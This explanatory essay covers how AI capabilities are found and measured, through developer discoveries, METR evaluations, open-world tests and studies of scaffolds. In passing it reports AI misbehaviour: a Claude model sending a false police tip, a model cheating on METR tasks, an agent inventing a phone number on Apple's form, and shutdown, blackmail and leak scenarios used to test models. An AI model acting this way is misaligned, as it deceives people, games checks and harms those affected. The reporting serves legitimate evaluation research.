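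OpenAI staff gave the model the unit distance problem as part of a collection of Erdős's problems, to test whether it could contribute to research. The model produced the proof in a single run, according to Alon, Bloom and colleagues in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, and people then used Codex to improve the exposition. Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory involved. Litt was soon convinced, and he and eight others published a simplified proof. OpenAI then measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation.

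The reflections in that paper help explain why a developer obtained the result first. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem but never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom thinks a human would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, doubt Erdős, believe that other number systems were worth exploring and know the relevant theory. The model combined wide knowledge with persistence in an approach that a person might have dismissed. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from "trawling through entire problem lists". Companies with strong unreleased models and large computing budgets are well suited to that kind of search.

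Developers do depend on others for lists of problems. Bloom had included this problem in a "Top 10 Erdős Problems" post a month before the announcement, partly to show that not all of Erdős's problems were easy. OpenAI did not say how many problems were in its collection or how many the model failed to solve, so the result shows that the model can do such work, but not how often.

On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. The researcher Sophie Huiberts called them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution is an algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of variables and constraints, however many digits the data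 have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The simplex method, the best-known method for linear programming, moves from corner to corner along these edges, so the disproof means no version of it can be fast on every problem.

Specialists had posed both questions long before OpenAI put them to its models. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture, so nobody has to trust OpenAI's judgement that the argument is right. Pachocki recalls solutions to long-standing questions arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. The company's staff therefore recognised that this ability was general well before outsiders could.

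*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, also dated 24 November, reports that OpenAI used its general-purpose models to design proteins that would bind to chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in Nature, put the success rate at about 11% of designs.

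An ordinary user would struggle to discover this ability. Proteins that bind look no more plausible on a screen than proteins that don't, so somebody has to make and test them. Even then, at a success rate of 11%, a laboratory that tested ten designs would have a 31% chance of finding none that worked. With 50 designs, that chance falls to 0.3%. These figures assume that the designs are independent and all the targets are equally hard. A developer can pay for the larger experiment without knowing whether it will work, but so can a drug company once it has access to the model.

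In these cases, OpenAI was looking for useful abilities rather than dangerous ones, such as the hacking ability Anthropic discovered in Claude Mythos Preview before release. Both companies announced their own findings, and both gain from being first. The mathematical results can still be trusted because anyone qualified can check the proofs.

### The pace of research inside Anthropic

A developer's head start matters more if its models are improving quickly, because outsiders are then always studying an old one. METR tried to measure the pace of improvement at Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to a German repost of METR's summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They interviewed Anthropic staff and saw figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and computing power, benchmark results for internal models,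 and forecasts for future ones.

METR estimated that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi quotes these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's part in the research, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the share at about 80%. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2.

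Including Anthropic's newer internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that hard to defend. An outsider with only the public record could have missed a change that was visible inside the company.

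The cause is harder to establish than the pace. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that speedup. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025 and looks similar, so it may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. Unlike nostalgebraist, METR had seen Anthropic's reinforcement learning data. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check whether the data rule out his explanation.

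Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 argument on METR's *Notes* page, Thomas Kwa used this figure to argue that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done. The effect on the models could still be smaller, since research also needs chips and time for experiments to run.

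METR's work supports the claim that developers hold the best evidence, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they understand it. According to METR, Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and outsiders took eleven weeks inside the company to produce the estimate.

### What developers missed

The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 had passed its pre-deployment tests. Despite having every advantage described above, OpenAI discovered the model's unwanted behaviour only in monitored internal use, when its staff gave the model real work.

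This partly supports the case that developers know first. OpenAI's staff saw the problem through their own monitoring before the public had the model. But they saw it through long use on real tasks, which is supposed to be users' strength. Employees can stand in for users in this way, although there are far fewer of them and their work is much less varied.

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, fits this case less well. During evaluations and internal work, Claude took actions on real websites that nobody at the company intended, including sites run by US government agencies. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and, according to Fortune, later called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".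 Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A defender of the developers can reply that both companies knew their models had the relevant abilities. Anthropic knew that Claude could fill in a web form. It failed to predict that Claude would fill in that particular one, which is different from not knowing what Claude could do.

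The reply is right about the police tip, since nobody learned from it that language models can write a plausible message. The reply is less convincing for long-running work, where conduct and ability are harder to separate. Pursuing a goal for many hours, and finding another way when the first attempt fails, is itself an ability. A developer that has watched a model only on shorter tasks doesn't know whether the model can do this, even if it has tested every individual skill the model would need.

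The two-month delay also suggests that developers can miss abilities their models show. Anthropic controlled both the model and the evaluation, yet did not notice the model's action in time to satisfy the people it affected. Developers learn little from the evidence they hold until someone looks at it, and the volume of AI work inside these companies is growing quickly. A false police report at least gives someone a reason to complain. If a model in the same evaluation had shown a harmless new skill that no one was scoring, nobody would have had a reason to go back and look.

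## The case for independent evaluators

A user who discovers that a model can do something rarely knows how often it fails, and a developer who does know may not tell anyone. After the AI Dungeon players' discovery and OpenAI's unit distance proof, the public knew that an ability existed but couldn't tell its extent.

Finding out what a model can do takes a controlled test. Someone has to choose the tasks before seeing the results, count the failures, and give other models the same tasks under the same conditions. Developers can do all this, but they also sell the model. A high score in programming attracts customers, and a low score in hacking can help a developer avoid a delayed release, so developers have reasons to overstate some abilities and understate others. Outsiders cannot tell from a published score whether a developer has done either.

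*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that AI gets less outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that experience in other industries justifies distrust of companies "checking their own homework". Readers of a developer's results rarely know the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or left out a bad result. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems, said in a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that when companies write and grade their own tests, the results can be biased and may not apply beyond the settings the companies chose.

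Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if outside assessment became normal. But the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), partly agrees with the argument, writing that outside assessments can, in appropriate contexts, confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise. Governments have also built their own evaluation capacity. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and now focuses on how to test models well.

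### From question sets to simulated threats

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes automated evaluations as repeatable tests in which no person judges the individual answers, and another language model often scores them. An evaluator can cheaply put the same thousand questions to 20 models and compare the results. The scores show what a model can work out in one reply, but not whether it can complete a task that takes many steps.

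Evaluators test a model by giving it tools and a computer and checking what it produces. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts hacking tasks into four levels, for technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners and experts, so readers can see roughly whose work a model can do. The institute also uses simplified versions of threats that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage in full, such as a model copying itself to other computers.

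Other simulations test what a model chooses to do. In one, an AI system learns that an executive is about to delete it. The executive is then trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the system can cancel the emergency services. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, ten times on this scenario and ten times on each of two others, about blackmail and leaking documents. The model never took the harmful action, but with only thirty runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%. The tests also measure the model's inclinations more than its abilities.

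No evaluator can test everything. According to a summary by the AI Security Institute, France's national evaluation institute recommends that evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise first ask whether a result would matter to a decision. Many evaluators concentrate on dangerous abilities, because these bear on whether a developer should release a model, and they are unlikely to test whether a model can, for example, spot a forged invoice.

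### How a METR report combines tests with assurances

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an evaluator draws a conclusion from test scores. METR wanted to know whether this model, or any that OpenAI might build in the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or could acquire and defend the resources it would need to run outside human control.

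It began with the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR had estimates of how long each of 170 tasks takes a person, mostly from contractors who had done them. The model attempted every task, and METR fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs, h the time horizon and k a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

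P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

METR estimated the new model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The model reached 80% success on tasks of about 30 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points, fitted to the logarithm of task length, implies that it would complete an eight-hour task about 29% of the time. GPT-5's time horizon on the same test was 2 hours 17 minutes, 25 minutes shorter. A developer's announcement that the new model "can work for hours" would not have shown how small this improvement was.

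METR then checked whether the estimate was too low. It let the model use up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found little gain beyond 5 million. It also tried other scaffolds and read failed runs. Seven tasks turned out to be faulty, and leaving them out raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, well within the original interval. The model also failed all five attempts at each of two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours.

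METR projected the past growth of OpenAI's time horizons forward and took the upper end of the range. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models about 60 days before release. This gave a worst case of about 13.5 hours by April 2026. METR judged that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger, partly because agents usually do worse in messy real work than on its tests.

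Several of these steps depended on facts that METR could not test, so it sent OpenAI a checklist. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and knew of nothing that contradicted METR's main results. METR did not verify the answers and assumed they were true. It had first used such a checklist for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says those answers made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

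A specific written answer is better evidence than silence, because someone at the company has to check it and might later have to explain why it was wrong. But a conclusion that relies on the company's answer is only partly independent. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with auditors relying more on what the company provides at the lower levels. They describe the lowest level as the best current practice and consider the top two not yet feasible.

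METR also had little time. It first got access to an early version of the model on 4 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the final version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

In June 2026, METR (2026) had better access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning, a version with its guardrails removed and a guide to the company's own scaffold. By January, METR (2026) had also enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least eight hours had risen from 14 to 31. Even so, it did not consider any of its time-horizon estimates for the model robust, largely because the model cheated so often. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

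METR also checks developers' arguments without running a full set of tests itself. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of automating AI research. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and gave METR non-public evidence for a review of that argument, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This kind of review can expose a weak argument, but it is less likely to turn up an ability that the developer never looked for.

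### How independent evaluators are

METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* report commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The companies do give METR free use of their models, which it needs for its research.

METR depends on developers for access. It can study a closed model after release, but it cannot test one beforehand unless the developer agrees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers cooperated in 12. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which publish their models' weights.

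OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both of the METR reports described above. METR says the two sides informally understood that the review was about confidential information, and that the review changed none of the reports' conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

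Evaluators can be biased too. METR exists because its staff and donors take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, which might incline it to find danger, though its judgment that neither of these two models could automate AI research suggests otherwise. Staff time is a more practical limitation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that METR measures some models only after a delay and skips others entirely.

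### Why benchmarks err in both directions

All these tests measure abilities that somebody thought of in advance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains why such tests can overstate or understate what a model can do, and proposes a way to look beyond them.

Benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can also train models on tasks precise enough to grade automatically. A model may improve at these tasks without getting better at the work they represent. Test questions also leak into training data, and a sandbox (an isolated test environment) leaves out much of the confusion of real work.

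Benchmarks can understate ability because an agent may fail for incidental reasons, such as being blocked by a website's test for human users. Small budgets can also hide ability. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 on Claude agents that wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. It could compile the Linux kernel. A benchmark with 200 tasks of that size would cost $4 million for each model, so benchmark designers choose smaller tasks, and the results don't show what the model would do with a larger budget.

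An open-world evaluation uses one or a few long, realistic tasks and relies on people to read closely what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues compare evaluations along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox | Real services, platforms or users |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, with many dependent steps |
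| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Also to clear obstacles unrelated to the ability |
| Method of evaluation | One score across many runs | Close analysis of the agent's logs |

No single dimension decides whether a project counts as an open-world evaluation. The compiler project counts even though the agents worked in a sandbox. Anthropic's search for security flaws in the Firefox browser took place in a real setting, but Kapoor and colleagues do not count it because its main purpose was to fix the flaws.

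### The App Store experiment

For the first evaluation in a planned series called CRUX, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already tested programming, so the team was more interested in how the agent handled certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy, compliance questionnaires and Apple's review.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. The team gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and told it that it was being evaluated. They held two rehearsals to find faults in the set-up, without submitting anything to Apple. Preparing the set-up took about eight hours of staff time and $50.

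In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, but four of those times had nothing to do with the agent's ability. For example, Apple's security system blocks software from approving certain logins, and OpenClaw crashed once. The only avoidable intervention came when the agent could not find login details it already had. After a team member prompted it, the agent found a stored key and carried on.

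The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision, because the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The team had not set out to test whether the agent could do this, and they would have missed it if they had recorded only whether the app was published.

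The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction, though it had asked for help with the login details. Kapoor and colleagues suspect they encouraged this by telling the agent they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple approved the app despite the made-up number, a sound switch that did nothing and badly formatted screenshots.

The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers could use agents in the same way. A spammer would pay for the set-up only once and could then submit many apps.

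### What a single run can show

A single success is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails 95% of the time could still publish an app on its first attempt, so this result alone cannot rule out a 5% success rate. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that such tests are a poor way to rank models, because chance differences between runs can exceed the differences between agents. Where possible, they want evaluators to report the success rate for a given budget, or the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Twenty runs at $1,000 each would cost $20,000, although less frequent checking would make them much cheaper.

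An agent's success rate matters more to some people than to others. Apple can prepare for spam without knowing whether agents succeed 20% or 90% of the time, but a company that wants an agent to handle its app submissions needs to know.

Nobody can repeat Kapoor and colleagues' run exactly, because Apple may change its forms and a later agent could find the published account online. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, replicate it. Kapoor and colleagues released their full logs, so other researchers can at least check what happened. Many earlier experiments can't be checked this way. The team surveyed ten, which cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, and found that often only the people who ran an experiment had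 written about it.

Open-world evaluations can also show where agents fall short. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results as conference submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and money for GPUs. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold had a similar outcome.

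The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, and the sample was only two papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses a larger sample. Agents receive a published paper, its code and data, and a direction for a follow-up study, and scientists verify the grading criteria. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents met all three conditions for passing. Grading took about 28 minutes per submission, whereas Kirgis and colleagues needed days of an expert's time, so written criteria can make open-ended tests much less time-consuming to repeat.

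These failures are compatible with OpenAI's mathematical successes. The unit distance problem had a precise statement, and experts could check a proof. In the two papers, the agents had to decide what evidence would settle the question and when to abandon a bad approach.

### Letting a model invent the tests

People still have to think of the task in an open-world evaluation. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, give that job to a model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", though the same model can play both parts. They work in a loop:

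1. The scientist looks at a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new family of tasks as a Python program, including the instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the program for mistakes and adjusts the difficulty to how easily the subject solves the tasks.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
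4. The subject attempts the tasks, reasoning step by step. Code scores the answers if there is a single correct one. Otherwise GPT-4o judges them.
5. The results go into the archive, as a discovered capability if the subject succeeds consistently or as a failure mode if it consistently fails. The loop then starts again.

When GPT-4o both set the tasks and attempted them, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about 10 cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including legal interpretation, programming and poetry. GPT-4o solved a variant of a famous logic puzzle with 17 clues. But when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12, an error on a task so easy that a human tester might not have thought to check it.

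About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end of the loop. The choice of scientist also mattered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for an underwater species that communicates by echolocation. A model therefore misses things as a tester, just as a human team does, and Lu and colleagues suggest using several models.

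They asked people recruited online to check the results for GPT-4o. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To compare the automatic scores with human judgement, Lu and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two rates: how many of the answers marked correct really were correct, and how many of the correct answers were marked as such. Treating the participants' verdicts as the truth, the F1 score was 0.86 out of a possible 1. The full breakdown is less reassuring:

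| | Automatic score: correct | Automatic score: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| People: incorrect | 17.0% | 4.5% |

People judged 21.5% of the answers wrong, and the automatic scoring accepted almost four fifths of those. The F1 score gives no credit for rejecting wrong answers, and most answers were right, so a scorer that accepted everything would have reached 0.88. Lu and colleagues call the bias slight and report that agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, where the participants may also have made mistakes. But false successes are a serious problem for a method meant to find new abilities, because they are the same error that led people to believe ChatGPT could open web pages. The findings are most trustworthy where code can check the answer, and Lu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to existing tests.

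They tested it only on text tasks with a single reply, so it could not have found an agent's ability to get an app through Apple's review. They expected newer reasoning models to make better scientists. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which a model writes the next "interestingly new task family" and adjusts later tasks based on how difficult earlier ones were.

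## How much first tests miss

Evaluators can learn more about a model by inventing new tasks or by repeating old ones in a better set-up. Repeating old tasks measures the elicitation gap, which is how much more the model can do than its first tests showed. If the gap is large, discovery continues long after release, and users and application builders may do much of it. If the gap is small, a developer that tests carefully already knows most of what its model can do. Researchers have measured the gap in many ways since 2023, with results ranging from no detectable difference to a hundredfold saving.

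### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed ways to improve a model after its main training run, such as giving it tools, showing it solved examples or having it write many answers and pick the best. Other researchers had tried these techniques on different benchmarks, which made the improvements hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues converted them into training computation. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

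C′ / C.

Toolformer, for example, is a small language model whose developers trained it further to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. On these tests, the extra training therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have, while using about 0.1% of the original amount.

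Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some above 20. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many people could improve a frontier model cheaply, perhaps in ways its developer had not foreseen, and that developers should leave a safety margin for such improvements.

The survey includes no new experiments, and its figures mostly come from the papers that introduced each technique. Inventors tend to pick tasks where their technique helps. More training improves almost everything, but a technique such as giving the model a calculator does nothing for translation. Developers also produced some of the gains themselves. The largest in the survey, more than 3,900 for following instructions, came from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-3.

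In March 2024 METR tried to measure how much more outsiders could get out of a model after its developer had finished working on it. It tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions, using the same simple scaffold, which could run commands and Python code. The model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks before any post-training. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 made about as much difference.

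METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work by writing better prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Together these changes raised the success rate by another 8 points, to 38%, but a gain that small could be due to chance.

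Both figures are rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% is probably too low and the estimate of OpenAI's contribution too high. METR could retrain GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and a group with the weights might have gained more than 8 points. Outsiders can also easily make a model perform worse. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold running on the same model.

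The two studies are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues mostly measured gains over models that lacked the technique, while METR measured the gains that remained after a developer had made the easy improvements. Developers also adopt techniques that others find, as they did with step-by-step reasoning, so a technique that helps a great deal one year may add nothing the next.

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

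METR runs most of its time-horizon tests in two general-purpose scaffolds, and sceptics ask whether this makes its estimates too low. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their scaffolds for programmers, Claude Code and Codex, and each company has tuned its scaffold to its own models. In February 2026 METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds.

In ReAct, the simpler of METR's scaffolds, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex.

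METR used bootstrapping to check whether the differences in time horizon could be due to which tasks happened to be in the suite. It repeatedly drew a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated both time horizons for each new set. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Codex had a longer time horizon than Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests that Codex did slightly worse, but by the usual standard the difference would be significant only if Codex lost in at least 97.5% of samples.

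To check whether the commercial scaffolds had run out of tokens, METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR concedes that its adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might do better in that scaffold, but it doubts that this would more than double the time horizon. Even a smaller gain could matter, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was only 18% longer than GPT-5's on the same test.

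Based on the logs, another possible reason for the result is that METR tested these products without a user, whereas people usually check in while using them. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who did not exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan but submitted it anyway. A programmer who was watching would have told it to start again.

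### Scaffolds that made a large difference

*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown et al., 2026) reports a much larger effect, based on an analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL reports the accuracy and cost of 18 models on benchmarks for programming, web browsing and scientific work. It usually runs each model in two scaffolds, a general one and one built for the specific benchmark.

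In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, so changing the scaffold can lower the price as much as two years of progress would. Most of the specialised scaffolds also raised accuracy, but some did so by using many more tokens.

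On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between models' scores in the two scaffolds was 0.17. This means two models had about a 58% chance, (1 + τ)/2, of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, which is little better than chance. Someone who tested each model in only one scaffold could easily have picked the wrong one as the strongest.

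Gundlach and colleagues also predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of a run, which together accounted for about half of the variation. Adding the scaffold improved this prediction more than adding the model did. Because the prediction already includes price, a scaffold that saves money counts as important even if it solves no additional tasks.

Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which also makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports the same problem in another collection of results, where leaving out one benchmark-scaffold pairing could change the estimated scaffold effect considerably. All the gains are relative to HAL's general scaffold, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a weaker baseline would have made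 the alternatives look even better.

Other comparisons hold the model fixed and look only at accuracy. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites HAL results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small experiment that ran three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's score differed by up to 27 points between scaffolds, but with 15 tasks and one attempt at each, that is a difference of four tasks. ReAct, which had done as well as Claude Code in METR's test, scored lowest with all three models.

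*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to METR's. For open-weight models tested on repairs to real software, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy.

### What "82% of model performance" means

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about untapped ability in the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier*, which is that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. They ran each of 21 models ten times on every question from 16 benchmarks. On average, the best single model for each benchmark answered 82.4% of the questions correctly.

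Fowler and colleagues then calculated how accurate someone could be by combining the models. Accuracy would rise to 88.8% if this person always knew in advance which model was most likely to get each question right. It would rise to 95.2% if they instead collected all ten answers from each of the 21 models and had a free, infallible judge to pick out a correct one whenever there was one.

The 82% is the resulting fall in the error rate. On each benchmark, Fowler and colleagues divided the errors that disappeared by the errors that the best single model had made, and then averaged the 16 results. This gives great weight to benchmarks on which there were few errors to begin with. On one set of Python exercises accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, a gain of 2.6 points that enters the average as a 100% improvement. From the average accuracies, the fall in errors is

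(17.6 − 4.8) / 17.6 ≈ 73%.

Neither percentage is a share of performance. If 95.2% is the performance that the models can reach together, the best single model already showed about 87% of it (82.4/95.2). Benchmarks would then have missed about 13%, but that figure applies to the 21 models as a group, not to any one of them.

Even the 13% depends on the infallible judge. The combined models reached 100% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of science questions with four possible answers each, but with 210 answers to each question, random guessing would almost certainly have reached 100% too. The method also raised the average cost from 17 cents to $9.34, about 55 times as much, not counting the judge. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that real judges make mistakes and cost money, and they expect that cleverer methods could get similar gains for less.

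The calculation is more informative when answers can be checked reliably. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent works at a command line and automatic tests check the result, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 74.2%, and the cost rose from $2.61 to $123. Someone with a hard programming task, good tests and money to spend could therefore get better results than any single run of the best model would lead them to expect.

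### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many moves this takes compared with a human player. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tests every model in the same minimal scaffold.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. Its staff read the logs and, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), found that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also began to drop the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept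 the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that a standard approach without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. By September 2026 it was publishing scores both with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. The gap was largest when the model did little reasoning before each move. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard scaffold and 98.0% in the adapted one.

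Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in the adapted scaffold in November, for $4,100, and 70.3% in the standard one, for $24,200, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi quotes. Someone who saw only the standard score would have concluded that the model fails a good part of a benchmark it can complete.

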